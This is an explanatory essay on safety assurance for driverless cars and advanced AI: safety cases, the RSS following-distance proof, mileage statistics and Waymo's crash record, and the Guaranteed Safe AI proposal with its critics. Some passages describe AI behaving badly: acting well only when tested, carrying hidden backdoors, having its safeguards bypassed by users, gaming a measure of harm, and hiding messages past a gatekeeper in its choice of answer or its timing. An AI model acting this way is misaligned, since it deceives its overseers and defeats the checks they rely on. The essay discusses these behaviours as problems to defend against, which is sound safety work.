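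Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases may do harm even apart from their cost. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, reject some of the criticism because it assumes that engineers write the case only at the end of development. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk, but point out that most other safety activities lack good evidence of their effectiveness too.

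Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) defend safety cases differently in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. They regard a safety case as a shared way of thinking about risk, with the document as only one part. They agree that without this way of thinking, the work can become a bureaucratic exercise. They also acknowledge that industries adopt safety cases because the method seems sensible, not because conclusive evidence shows that it works.

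The SMIRK safety case concludes that the system met every requirement, even though its own results include a broken limit and a group of pedestrians whom the novelty detector often rejects. Readers can find these problems because the requirements and detailed results were published together. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest assigning a separate team to build a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. That team would need only one strong defeater, so it would have good reason to check the results for each figure separately.

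## Driverless cars: estimating from mileage what no proof covers

SMIRK's safety case could fall back on a human driver, but a driverless car has none, and it shares the road with people whose behaviour no proof can guarantee. Engineers at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, still looked for a safety property they could prove. Their paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules with a proof that a car following them never causes a collision.

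The word "causes" is deliberate, because a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can't stop one of them from hitting it. It could rule this out only by staying off the road.

### The safe following distance

The simplest RSS rule concerns the gap to the car in front. Suppose that car brakes at a rate of up to a_max. The car behind needs ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to a_accel in that time, after which it brakes at a rate of at least a_min. The smallest safe gap is

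d = v_r·ρ + ½·a_accel·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_accel)²/(2·a_min) − v_f²/(2·a_max),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the front car's stopping distance.

Take two cars at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a_accel = 2, a_min = 6 and a_max = 8 metres per second squared. Then

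d = 12.5 + 0.25 + 56.3 − 39.1 = 30 metres.

The proof is an induction over time. While the gap is larger than d, the rear car's driving is unrestricted. Once the gap becomes too small, the car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. By the definition of d, it can't hit the front car in the meantime, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too small. If several cars are nearby, the car calculates a limit for each one and obeys the strictest.

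Other rules deal with cutting in, right of way and places with limited visibility. If every road user followed all of them, there would be no collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study, gives a machine-checked proof for the direction of travel. It also derives monitors from the formal model, which report when a simulated car departs from the model.

The guarantee depends on how other drivers behave. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the rear car can hit it at 35 km/h. Setting a_max to infinity would remove this assumption, but the safe gap would grow to 69 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic couldn't flow normally. They want regulators to choose the values.

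The proof also assumes correct perception. A car that overestimates the 30-metre gap by 3 metres can hit the car in front at 22 km/h even if everyone brakes as assumed, and it doesn't keep any distance from a car it hasn't detected. RSS can't predict how often these errors happen, so their frequency has to be measured.

### How many miles without a death

Suppose a fleet has the same small probability p of a fatal crash in every mile, independently of the other miles. The chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the fleet does so, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/n.

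*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet has to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles.

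Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that driverless cars match the human rate.

Mobileye's target is much stricter. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at most one death in a billion hours, a thousand times better than their estimate for human drivers, and calculate that demonstrating this would take 30 billion miles of testing. That figure is optimistic because it corresponds to a billion hours, and a car exactly at the limit would have a 37% chance of driving that long without a death. For 95% confidence, the fleet would need about three billion hours without a death.

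They hope to avoid this by proving the planning safe and testing the sensing separately, with at least two independent subsystems to detect each object. They estimate that this would require only about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. A rough calculation is consistent with that estimate. If each of two subsystems runs for 100,000 hours without a dangerous error, its error rate is below about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the errors are independent, the probability that both subsystems err in the same hour is about 10⁻⁹. But if just 1% of the errors affect both subsystems, for example because of glare or heavy spray, the joint rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, more than 300 times higher. Testing for 100,000 hours is far too short to rule out a shared error rate that low.

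### Waymo's 271 million miles

The robotaxi company Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crash rates per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
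| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row amounts to about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. The small count is not a serious problem here, because even the 95% upper bound, about 0.03 crashes per million miles, is only a seventh of the human rate.

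The comparison has some weaknesses. Waymo classifies serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" when it can't get the report in time. It adjusts the human figures for where its cars drive within each city, but not for the time of day. It also doesn't adjust for serious human crashes that nobody reported to the police, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. Outside researchers reached a similar overall conclusion in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They judged that 64 of Waymo's crashes in about 50 million driverless miles were serious enough for a police report.

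The improvement varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo had 15 intersection crashes with injuries, compared with the 404 expected at the human rate. It had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, compared with 169 expected. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the 88 include any in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind, which RSS could not have prevented.

Although 271 million is very close to 275 million, these figures don't show that Waymo matches the human death rate. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison. Any count would also depend on which deaths to include. In August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A count that ignores fault would include his death, but a count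 of collisions that Waymo caused presumably wouldn't. (The published figures leave it out in any case, because they end in June and don't cover Dallas.)

Waymo uses a safety case, rather than these figures, to argue that its cars are safe enough. The top-level goal of the safety case is the "absence of unreasonable risk" (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and Schnelle, 2023). Before a deployment, the company assesses the system against twelve acceptance criteria, which it has made public (Waymo, 2025). *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the decision to deploy as an evaluation of the new deployment's residual risk. The crash data then serve as a check on whether the process worked.

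Waymo's mileage is still too low to estimate its rate of fatal crashes, so it also uses simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the Waymo software in place of one driver at a time. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object to such evidence generally, because a simulator may predict one driving system's accident rate accurately and still be wrong about another's. The second system may do something odd that confuses real drivers in a way nobody has modelled.

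### Failures that come in groups

The 3/n rule assumes that miles are independent. But the cars in a fleet run similar software, so if one car handles a situation badly, the others probably will too.

For example, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists 13 cases in which Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones in spring 2026. These failures fell on just three days. One happened on April 11. Five more happened on April 19, all in Phoenix, where the cars drove past signs closing the ramps. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

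A record without failures is weaker evidence for the same reason. If miles come in groups of ten that all go well or all go badly, 271 million miles count as only 27 million independent ones, and the upper bound is ten times higher. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study what an assessor can conclude when tests may be correlated.

Mileage evidence also depends on where the miles were driven. Waymo's crash comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has driven too few miles on freeways. More surface-street miles can't show how the cars respond to a freeway lane closed for construction.

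### When driving conditions change

Suppose the cars fail with probability p per trip under test conditions. If the new conditions make no situation more than w times likelier than before, the new failure probability is at most w·p, because the failure probability is a sum over all the situations in which the car fails, and each term grows by a factor of at most w. For example, if rain goes from 2% of trips to 10% and the mix of rainy trips stays the same, w is 5.

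This bound is cautious. Los Angeles accounts for about a quarter of Waymo's miles. If the company drove only there, Los Angeles situations would be about four times as common in its driving, so w would be about 4. The bound on injury crashes would then be 4 × 0.67 = 2.7 per million miles, about three times the measured Los Angeles rate of 0.86.

For a situation that never occurred in the test, w is infinite. None of the cities in Waymo's data has much snow. Suppose the company expands to a city where it snows on 1% of trips and everything else stays the same. The total variation distance d between the old and new conditions, which is the largest difference in the probability of any set of situations, is then 0.01. If d is all that an assessor knows about the change, the best available bound is p + d. With p = 10⁻⁶, this gives

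0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001,

or slightly more than 1%. The guarantee has become ten thousand times weaker because nothing in the data rules out a failure on every snowy trip. More driving in Phoenix would lower p, but it can't get the bound below 1%.

A company whose cars have not been tested in snow can either test them there or keep them out of it. Waymo chose to limit its cars' exposure to floods. On April 20, 2026, one of its cars detected possibly impassable floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, and drove on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by using weather-based controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. These restrictions provide no new evidence about how the cars handle floodwater, but they make encounters with it rarer, by an amount that depends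 on how well Waymo can predict floods.

### New cities and new software

Driving conditions change with every new city. In California, a company must get the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to approve an amended application before it expands the area where its cars operate, according to the state's utilities commission (CPUC, 2026).

Results from the existing cities give some reason for optimism about new ones. Human drivers' rate of injury crashes ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's stays between 0.52 and 0.86 in all five cities. Waymo's rate would probably be similar in a sixth city with similar roads and weather, but it might be different in Boston in January.

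Software updates are harder to deal with. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing a single line of the planning software means restarting the mileage count, since nobody can know whether the change introduced a new failure. Waymo instead combines the miles from all its releases. Critics could fairly object that this measures an average over past software, some of which no longer runs on any car. But restarting the count with each release would make mileage almost useless as evidence. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and replaces its software every six weeks, each release gets 24 million miles. Even without a death, the upper bound on its death rate would be 12.5 per 100 million miles, over eleven times the human rate.

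A compromise is to model the trend. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted reliability growth models to the occasions when a human driver took over during 51 months of Waymo's road tests. They recommend such models for planning tests. But a trend can't establish that the next update is safe, and some of Waymo's updates give reason not to assume it is.

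Waymo began correcting the construction-zone problem in June 2026 and resumed freeway driving later that month. In November, California barred its cars from freeways, and days later the company issued two more recalls, one for driving in closed freeway lanes (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The California DMV had called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", while Waymo said the closed-lane problem had led to no reported collisions or injuries, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

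An earlier recall concerned cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo said it finished installing the correction on November 17, 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after that date (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*).

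### Using the miles where the proof stops

A proof can reduce the test mileage a fleet needs, but only if testers concentrate their driving on situations the proof doesn't cover. Suppose a proof rules out fatal crashes in the situations that make up 95% of driving. The other 5% can then have a death rate 20 times the overall target, because it accounts for only a twentieth of the miles. Showing that the rate is no higher takes about 14 million miles in those situations without a death, a twentieth of the 275 million needed without the proof.

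All 14 million miles have to come from the 5% of driving that the proof doesn't cover. A fleet that drives normally would still need 275 million miles to collect them, so the proof doesn't reduce the mileage that fleet needs.

Reliability models generalise this calculation. They divide the possible situations into regions, take the failure rate in each from a proof or from tests, and weight it by how often the region occurs in use. The weights come from the operational profile, and errors in them change the result. If the unverified situations actually make up 10% of driving, the same 14 million miles support a limit only half as strict.

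Testers also can't seek out every unverified situation. They can drive at night or in the rain, but they can't arrange for strangers to brake harder than RSS assumes. They need test tracks, simulation, or recordings from a very large number of ordinary cars to study such events.

### Probability of perfection

The discussion so far has treated the proof as certain and its limited coverage as the problem. An assessor may also doubt that the verified part is free of faults, and can express their confidence in it as a probability of perfection, meaning the probability that it has no faults.

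Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed how to use this figure for a system with two channels. Suppose a car has a learned driver and a simple verified guard, and it crashes only if both fail. The two are unlikely to fail independently, but a perfect guard never fails, so the probability of a crash is at most the probability that the driver fails times the probability that the guard is imperfect. If the driver fails on one trip in 10,000 and the guard has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the chance of a crash is at most one in a million per trip.

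As before, "perfect" has to cover the guard's sensors and requirements, and the assessor's doubts about the two channels must be unrelated. If both teams relied on the same mistaken idea of how cyclists behave, the true risk could be much higher.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Probability of perfection also makes a record without failures more informative. The opening section's formula for surviving n occasions needs an estimate of how often the system fails if it is faulty, and usually nobody has a good one. Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo showed that there is a worst possible failure rate, which an assessor can assume instead. This rate is neither very high nor very low, because faulty software that fails very often would probably have failed already, and software that fails very rarely probably won't fail soon.

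On his SRI page, Rushby gives the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that a system has no faults and has then seen it work m times without failure. The assessor can be reasonably confident that it will work another 10m times. In numbers, if y is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first m uses, the probability of surviving the next 10m is

(0.9 + 0.1·y¹¹)/(0.9 + 0.1·y).

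This has a minimum of 0.927, when y is about 0.78. Rushby says that without the initial 90%, m successes barely justify expecting another m.

Few people would be 90% confident that a driverless car has no faults at all, and Rushby expects even acceptable cars to have some fatal accidents. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, adapted the method to driverless cars. An assessor can start from partial knowledge, such as a confidence θ that the death rate is no higher than some low value ε. The worst case consistent with this puts the whole of θ exactly at ε and the rest just above the limit p that the assessor wants to establish. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is at most p is then at least

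θ·e^(−nε) / (θ·e^(−nε) + (1 − θ)·e^(−np)).

Let p be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and let ε be a tenth of p. The table shows how many death-free miles the assessor needs to reach 95% confidence.

| Initial confidence that the rate is at most a tenth of the human rate | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
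| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts at 90% needs only about a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. At 50%, the requirement is slightly higher than theirs, because the worst case puts the other half of the probability just above the limit, where miles without a death count against it most slowly. (The two 95% figures also mean different things. Kalra and Paddock's describes how often the method gives a correct bound, while this one is a degree of belief about a particular fleet.)

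### Where the initial confidence comes from

The obvious objection is that the result depends mostly on the initial confidence, θ. In the table, raising θ from 80% to 95% replaces 159 million miles of driving. A company that wants to deploy its cars has a strong incentive to find 95% plausible. The formula is conservative about everything else but takes θ as given, so it provides no check on whether that figure is wrong.

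A proof is one of the better reasons for a high θ, but the RSS proof covers braking and steering decisions, while much of the doubt is about perception. Rushby writes that driverless cars currently have a lot of driving experience but no prior assurance, because the usual assurance methods don't work for learned components. He suggests testing perception by itself. Engineers would generate a simulated scene, compare it with the car's model of the scene, and then alter the scene, for example by obscuring lane markings, until the two no longer match. He calls the idea highly speculative.

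One can also check how good earlier estimates were. If a company is 90% confident in each of its releases, about nine in ten should turn out as expected. Waymo says its crash data help validate its release process in this way, and the low injury rates count in its favour. The record should also include the school-bus and construction-zone corrections, both of which Waymo judged ready for the road. NHTSA is now investigating the first, and a new recall for closed freeway lanes followed the second within five months.

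## Guaranteed safe AI: proofs relative to a model of the world

The RSS proof describes other drivers by a few numbers, such as how hard they may brake. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of proof to much more capable AI, including systems that might outwit the people testing them. It argues that such systems need a quantitative safety guarantee relative to an explicit model of the world. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who have warned that advanced AI could threaten human survival.

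### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal adds three components to an AI system:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, or an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

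An image classifier's certificate needs no world model because it only relates the network's input to its output. A claim such as "this system won't injure anyone" is about the consequences of an output, so the verifier needs a world model to work out what happens after the AI acts.

In many versions of the design, the AI can't act directly. An AI managing an electricity grid, for example, would propose a schedule for the next hour, along with a proof that no power line will overload at any level of demand the world model allows. A gatekeeper checks the proof and carries out the schedule only if the proof is valid. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it. The AI can be a huge neural network that nobody understands, because the proof is about the schedule rather than the network's weights.

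Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, checked against models that people wrote | Plain language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
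| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for a few simple properties | Tests with randomised details |
| 4 | Models proved to follow from physical laws | Logic, with neural networks linking human concepts to physical states | Automated attacks from outside |
| 5 | None, because the property holds in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | Automated attacks that use the AI's internal states |
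| 6 | | Handwritten and comprehensive | Search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof that people can read |

The levels in different columns aren't comparable. For strong guarantees, Dalrymple and colleagues require a verifier at level 8 or higher. They place hand-written world models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. That rating seems generous, because the aircraft model in the HorizontalCAS proof didn't come from physical laws, and the proof failed when the turn rates varied slightly.

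A specification can be easier to write for a whole system than for one of its parts. "Don't hit anyone" is easier to formalise than "recognise every pedestrian". But a rule against a chatbot giving harmful advice is very hard to formalise, because the harm depends on who follows the advice and in what circumstances. Designers could use a measurable substitute for harm, but a capable AI may satisfy the substitute without preventing the harm. For example, a system that has to minimise reported injuries could make injuries harder to report.

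### Why the proposal doesn't rely on testing

Even thorough testing can miss a serious failure. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A malicious developer could also build in a hidden behaviour that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

Dalrymple (2024) explains in *Safeguarded AI* that an evaluation covers only a sample of answers to a finite set of prompts, while users can write other prompts and connect the model to other software in ways nobody tested. He wants a guarantee that covers an infinite family of starting conditions.

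Two further problems are more specific to advanced AI. A system might recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then. Widespread use of powerful AI will change the world, so test conditions will go out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that any empirical evaluation depends on the strong assumption that the test inputs resemble those in actual use.

They compare this with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for formal proof, since bridge engineers also rely on load tests, inspections and generous safety margins. A world model can also go out of date when the world changes, as a test can.

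### Sound over-approximation

The proposal only requires a world model to include everything that could happen, not to predict exactly what will happen. Researchers call such a model a sound over-approximation.

Suppose a controller has to keep a chemical tank at or below 50 degrees. According to its world model, the temperature after the next step is

x + u + w,

where x is the current temperature, u is the change the controller makes, and w is a disturbance it can't control, such as heat from an impure ingredient. The model doesn't predict w, but states that it lies between −1 and 1. If the controller keeps x + u at or below 49, the temperature can't exceed 50 for any w in that range. The real disturbance may never be more than 0.7, so the model includes some events that never happen. This makes it imprecise, but what it states is still true.

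Suppose a valve sticks and w is 3. If x + u is 49, the temperature reaches 52. The theorem is still correct, because it covers only disturbances of up to 1. The engineers could have allowed for a disturbance of 3 by keeping x + u at or below 47. If the process works better at higher temperatures, running it two degrees cooler would reduce performance at every step to protect against a rare event. Allowing for a disturbance of 10 would lower the limit to 40, which may be too cold for the reaction to work.

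A wider premise therefore reduces performance. No proof can show that the premise is wide enough, so the engineers have to find out by observing the tank.

### Simplified models and unknown starting conditions

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answers its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025). One critic, Andrew Dickson, argues that any guarantee will be about a severely simplified representation of the world. In his example, NASA's Perseverance lander, formal verification covered the onboard software but not the landing itself, and a short circuit could still have ended the mission.

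Ammann agrees that a guarantee concerns a model, but replies that a simplified model can be sound without describing every detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot could beat most people. She acknowledges that nobody had proved a limit on the simulation's error. The robot therefore shows that a simple model can be useful, which is easier to show than soundness. A modelling error that loses a point also does much less harm than one that overheats a tank.

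Dickson's second objection is that a proof about the world needs detailed data on its starting state. The reply to this objection is stronger. The controller doesn't need to know the tank's exact temperature. If the thermometer may be wrong by up to 2 degrees, the controller can keep the measured temperature plus u at or below 47, which allows 2 degrees for thermometer error and 1 for the disturbance.

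However, somebody still has to establish that the thermometer is never wrong by more than 2 degrees. Calibration can do this for a tank, but nothing comparable exists for a human body. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

Ammann's most ambitious example concerns machines that synthesise DNA. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating an entire body. Ammann proposes checking only whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone. As a sound over-approximation, the check would also reject some useful gene therapies. Toxins would need a separate rule because they can do harm without infecting anyone. Ammann accepts that the wider defence system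 she builds on this check is beyond current capabilities.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, proposes a much simpler plan for these machines in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and a proof would show that the machine can't make anything else. This specification is exact, and the proof needs no model of the human body. The board still has to make the biological judgement when it decides what goes on the list.

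### Ranges of probability and short horizons

Some uncertainty is hard to express as a single probability. Suppose the chance of an overload is 0.1% under one model of electricity demand and 2% under another, and nobody knows which model is right. Averaging them would give about 1%, which is too low if the second model is correct. With imprecise probabilities, the verifier keeps both models and reports the worse figure, 2%. Ammann's reply relies on this method, which prevents false precision. But the 2% is an upper limit only if one of the two models is right, or at least doesn't underestimate the risk.

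Dalrymple and colleagues treat error in the world model itself in a similar way. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps relative to the model, the system is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.0001 and one step per minute, this is about 90% after 17 hours and 36% after a week. The value of ε has to come from comparing the model's predictions with observations, because the proof can't supply it.

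The formula also shows why proponents like short horizons. Dickson expects guarantees to last for short periods at best, and Ammann replies that even short-lived guarantees can be very useful. A plan that fixes the tank's next ten steps in advance has to allow for ten disturbances of 1 degree each, so it can't aim higher than 40 degrees. A controller that measures the temperature accurately after every step can aim for 49, because it only has to allow for one disturbance at a time.

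To stay safe beyond the short horizon, the system needs a fallback. Ammann suggests a simplex design, in which the proof only has to show that a backup controller could still take over. This works for a tank, which the backup can cool, but not for medical advice, which can't be retracted once a patient has followed it.

### Has the problem only moved?

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, objects that even a fairly small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that guaranteed safe AI uses a gatekeeper to check what a large model proposes and doesn't try to prove anything about the model's weights.

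His second objection is harder to answer. He says a developer who proves safety relative to a world model has taken the problem and "just moved it around a bit", because they must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Moving the problem can be worthwhile if it becomes easier to check, as Fonseca and colleagues' study of verified distributed systems showed. A world model could similarly help reviewers by listing assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden. But while the assumptions behind an operating-system kernel fit on a page, a model of a national electricity grid might have thousands, and an error in any of them could invalidate the guarantee.

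Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. They are right, but tests and proofs depend on different assumptions. If the valve stuck during a month of operating the real tank, the test would include that fault even if nobody had thought of it. A world model includes it only if the modelers allowed for it, either by modeling it explicitly or by giving w a wide enough range.

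They also argue that a dangerous AI would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This doesn't follow, because a model can be accurate enough to carry out one harmful plan without covering every way harm could occur, as a safety guarantee requires. The AI's own model might also be too complex for people to audit.

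Hatfield-Dodds's objection therefore still holds, but it matters little for a machine with a list of permitted DNA sequences and a great deal for a system that deals with people.

In a comment on Ammann's post, he adds that monitoring a system during operation is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This is his weakest point. The guarantee holds only while its premises do, and a monitor can check some of them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend both a monitor and a trustworthy backup for this reason. But the comment is fair as a criticism of the word "guaranteed", which could easily lead a buyer or a minister to overlook the conditions. Quinn, a newsletter writer who follows the field closely, tends to agree that some of its advocates have over-promised (*January-February 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, 2025).

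### Three of eight engineering steps

Bloomfield and Rushby welcome the proposal as an exception among AI safety plans, most of which they consider too dependent on weak methods such as red-teaming. They then compare it with the eight steps that engineers follow for critical systems such as aircraft flight controls:

| Step | What engineers do | Covered by the proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Environment | Describe the surroundings, including weather, people, and how sensors fail | Yes, by the world model |
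| 2. System requirements | State what the system should achieve, such as holding an altitude | No |
| 3. Hazard analysis | Find the circumstances that could lead to harm | No |
| 4. Safety requirements | Set constraints and acceptable failure rates | Yes, by the safety specification |
| 5. Requirements validation | Check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard | No |
| 6. System specification | Describe how the system will work | No |
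| 7. Implementation and verification | Build the system and show that it meets the safety requirements | Yes, by the verifier |
| 8. Assurance case | Argue that all of this is enough to justify using the system | No |

They accept that the other five steps may be implicit, but consider steps 3, 5 and 8 the most important, difficult and failure-prone. In this list, the aircraft accidents they trace to poor requirements are failures at step 5, sometimes along with earlier steps, rather than at step 7.

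Suppose, for example, that the engineers prove the tank never exceeds 50 degrees, but nobody notices that cooling it too quickly can crack the wall. The controller cools the tank sharply whenever it nears the limit, which is consistent with the proof, and eventually the wall cracks. Verification could not have revealed the problem because the world model contains only temperatures. Hazard analysis might have, if someone had asked what else could go wrong with a tank that repeatedly heats and cools.

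The steps also have to be repeated, because a safety measure can create new hazards. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers who add a fire suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay then have to consider what happens if that system fails.

Their criticism is still valid, but it identifies work the proposal is missing rather than a reason to abandon it. Dalrymple and colleagues address some of it, for example by calling for public deliberation about acceptable risks and suggesting that AI be used to criticise proposed specifications. But their definition of a guaranteed safe system doesn't require a hazard analysis, so a developer could satisfy it with a valid proof of an inadequate requirement. Steps 1 to 5 are especially difficult for general-purpose AI because its developer often doesn't know where people will use it.

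### Which systems could get a guarantee

Ammann states the proposal's limits more clearly than the original paper did. She thinks it suits areas that are scientifically well understood and not chaotic, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She doesn't think it is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. The original paper's examples include household robots, medical diagnosis and stabilising the climate, all of which depend heavily on human behaviour or on systems that nobody can model well.

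Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but current and near-future AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Another commenter asks how anyone could construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by a set of possible behaviours and requiring safety for all of them. This works when the set can be large without making the guarantee useless. For example, a grid operator can allow for any demand up to the capacity of the connections without modelling what people think. But if a persuasive AI could talk a person into almost anything, the set would have to include almost any behaviour, and few actions would be provably safe.

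One way around this is to limit what the AI can communicate. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the AI's solution is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or refuse, so it conveys at most one bit of information and can't hide a message in its choice of solution. Most practical tasks have many acceptable solutions. If 1,024 schedules meet the specification, the choice among them can carry ten bits. Ammann would accept a limit on the number of bits where uniqueness is impractical. A commenter points out that an AI could also signal through its response time, so the limit would have to cover timing too.

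Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that restricted systems can compete. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit software at the things it does best. He adds that a simple loop is enough to turn a tool that recommends actions into an agent that carries them out. Omohundro replies that this is why gatekeepers should protect the infrastructure an agent would act on.

The objection about scope is probably the most damaging, because none of the replies extends the guarantee to open-ended conversation or persuasion. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could add up to broad protection, especially if they secure power, water and computer systems. That would be valuable, but it is a different goal from guaranteeing the behaviour of a general-purpose AI.

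### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting the proposal into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Dalrymple, its first director, set out to disprove three claims with three demonstrations:

| Claim to disprove | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify real-world safety | A tool that experts in fields such as power grids or epidemics can use to write models and specifications |
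| AI that provably meets a specification can't compete | A learned controller, in simulation, with proven limits on risk and better performance than uncertified ones |
| Nobody would use such a system | An organisation that runs one in production |

He also had a political aim. Rival developers might find it rational to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers if researchers agreed that systems with guarantees could make advanced AI safe within 15 years and could meanwhile deliver more than 5% of unconstrained AI's economic value. He supported this claim with a simple game-theoretic model.

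In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the selection of a team to develop specialised AI for the second demonstration, according to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). It moved the £18 million for this work to the modelling and proof tools. Frontier models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, and he thought many of the capabilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway. He also thought the selection would more likely than not have ended with no successful team. ARIA said its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged.

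The programme later dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA said this was because rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. Ammann, the programme's new director, adds in its new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

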